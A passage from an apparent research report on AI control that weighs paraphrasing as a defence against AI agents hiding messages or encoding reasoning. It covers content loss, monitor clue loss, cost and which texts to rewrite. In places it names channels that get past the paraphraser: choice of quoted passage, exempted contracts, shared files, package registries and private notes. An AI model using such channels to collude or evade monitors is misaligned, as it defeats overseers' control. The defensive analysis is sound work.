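Long chains can do considerable damage even with strong models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. The three best models lost 3 to 6 percent of the content after two edits and about 25 percent on average after 20. These edits were more demanding than a paraphrase, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests a short test can make a chain look safer than it is.

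### Code, quotations, contracts and figures

Some texts depend on exact wording or values, so even a competent paraphraser can ruin them. Changing the words of a quotation makes it no longer a quotation. In a contract, replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into a permission, and a synonym for "the Supplier" could seem to refer to another party. A program can break if a paraphraser renames a function in one file but not another.

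Trusted software could protect figures by replacing them with labels before the rewrite and restoring them afterwards. Each label would have to stand for a whole phrase, such as "annual expenses of $18,742", including the unit and the time period, because in the twelvefold error the number stayed the same and the word before it changed.

Quotations allow a similar solution. The agent names a document and a passage, and the software copies the words from the source. The agent can then no longer hide a message in the wording, but it can still hide one in its choice of passage. If eight passages would serve equally well, that choice can carry 3 bits.

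Models handle code better than most other documents. Laban and colleagues found that 17 of 19 models could edit Python files repeatedly with almost no loss, but the models did worse on documents such as earnings statements. Paraphrasing code may lose more than editing it, because a paraphraser has to change whatever might carry a signal, while an editor can leave most lines alone. A defender can standardize the layout with an ordinary formatter and rerun the program's tests after any deeper change, though the tests will catch only the mistakes they cover.

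Contracts are harder to perturb because their wording is part of what the parties agree to. A defender could require standard clauses wherever they exist and have a person review the rest. If the defender exempts contracts from rewriting, a sender can hide its payload in them.

### Clues that a monitor loses

Rewriting can also make oversight worse. A paraphraser that smooths out the text may remove clues a monitor could use, such as an odd word, a misplaced hedge or a remark that the agent thinks it is in a test. *A False Average* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning to obscure its misconduct hardly affects a monitor when the agent's actions already reveal the misconduct, but that the monitor depended on the reasoning in about 23 percent of cases. A paraphraser not designed to hide misconduct should do less harm, but it could still weaken monitoring in those cases.

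Changing a text can also help a monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors caught more harmful tasks when they read summaries of an agent's activity, and that stronger monitors improved more. Even the damage from paraphrasing can be useful during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a paraphraser will garble reasoning it can't interpret. The model being trained then scores worse, which gives it an incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

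In deployment, a defender can avoid most of the loss by storing the original for the monitor and passing only the rewrite to the receiver. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the monitor read each original update before the paraphraser rewrote the ones that passed.

This solves only part of the problem, because the receiver acts on a text that the monitor never saw. Dineen and colleagues checked only the format of the rewritten text, so the false statements about logs under review reached the receiver. A second check would have to compare the two versions for changed facts. If a rewrite fails, the system shouldn't send the original, because a sender could then get its own wording through by writing text that is hard to paraphrase. The system could instead try another rewrite or ask a person to decide.

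The agents must also have no access to the stored originals. If a receiver can open the log, or if the monitor quotes the original in a warning that other agents read, the hidden message bypasses the paraphraser. An investigator, however, needs both versions to see what the sender wrote and what the receiver acted on.

### Price and delay

Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the cost by 5 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewriting an answer added 50 percent to the response time.

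The calculation is similar for any pair of models. Companies usually charge by the token, with separate rates for reading and writing. Let P be what the main model charges to write a token, and let a and b be what the paraphraser charges to read and write one. If the rewrite is as long as the original and the prompts are short, the extra price as a share of the original is

(a + b)/P

If the paraphraser is s times as fast as the main model and starts only when the text is complete, it adds a delay of 1/s of the time the main model took to write the text. The table uses illustrative prices and speeds, with reading a token costing a fifth as much as writing one.

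| Paraphraser | Extra price | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of the main model's price, twice as fast | 6% | 50% |
| A fifth of the price, three times as fast | 24% | 33% |
| A copy of the main model | 120% | 100% |

A defender who needs a strong paraphraser to avoid errors can therefore pay more for the rewrite than for the original. Rewrites may also be longer than the originals. In the loan experiment, the aggressive rewrites averaged from 10 percent shorter to 32 percent longer, depending on the code. A checker that reads both versions and writes a short verdict adds another 40 percent to the cost if it is as expensive as the main model, or 2 percent if it costs a twentieth as much.

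The relative overhead is lower when the main model writes a lot of reasoning before a short message. If it writes three tokens of reasoning for every token of the message, and the defender paraphrases only the message, all the percentages in the table fall to a quarter of their listed values. This assumes that the paraphraser doesn't reason at length itself. Paraphrasing the reasoning as well would undo this reduction, and the main model would have to wait for each part to be rewritten before continuing.

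### Every message or only those between instances

A defender can avoid much of the damage, expense and delay of rewriting by choosing which texts to rewrite. Suppose a group of agents writes 1,000 one-kilobyte passages during a job, sending 100 to each other and keeping the other 900 as their own notes and reasoning. The table uses the damage rates from the loan experiment and the price and delay from 2023.

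| | Rewrite all 1,000 passages | Rewrite only the 100 between instances |
|---|---|---|
| Passages damaged by a mild paraphraser | 30 | 3 |
| Passages damaged by an aggressive paraphraser | 160 | 16 |
| Extra price | 5% | 0.5% |
| Extra writing time | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that a fact survives 30 passages in a row, including 3 between instances | 74% | 97% |

The last row assumes that each rewrite has a 99 percent chance of keeping a given fact and that agents lose nothing when they copy from their own notes.

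Both policies treat messages between agents the same way, so the one that leaves notes and reasoning unchanged is no less effective against coordination through those messages. However, it does not disrupt encoded reasoning. A defender worried about that would have to rewrite the notes and reasoning too, and accept the drawbacks in the middle column.

The saving also depends on finding every passage that one instance sends to another. Going by the 2023 benchmark, a perfectly secure code could hide up to twice as much information in one passage the paraphraser missed as would get through in all 100 rewritten messages combined.

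Such a passage doesn't have to look like a message. It could be a comment in a shared file, an entry in a package registry like the one OpenAI's agents used, or an agent's private note that another copy can open later. It is therefore safer for the system to rewrite any text the first time an instance opens something another instance wrote, regardless of whom it addresses, and to give every later reader that same version.
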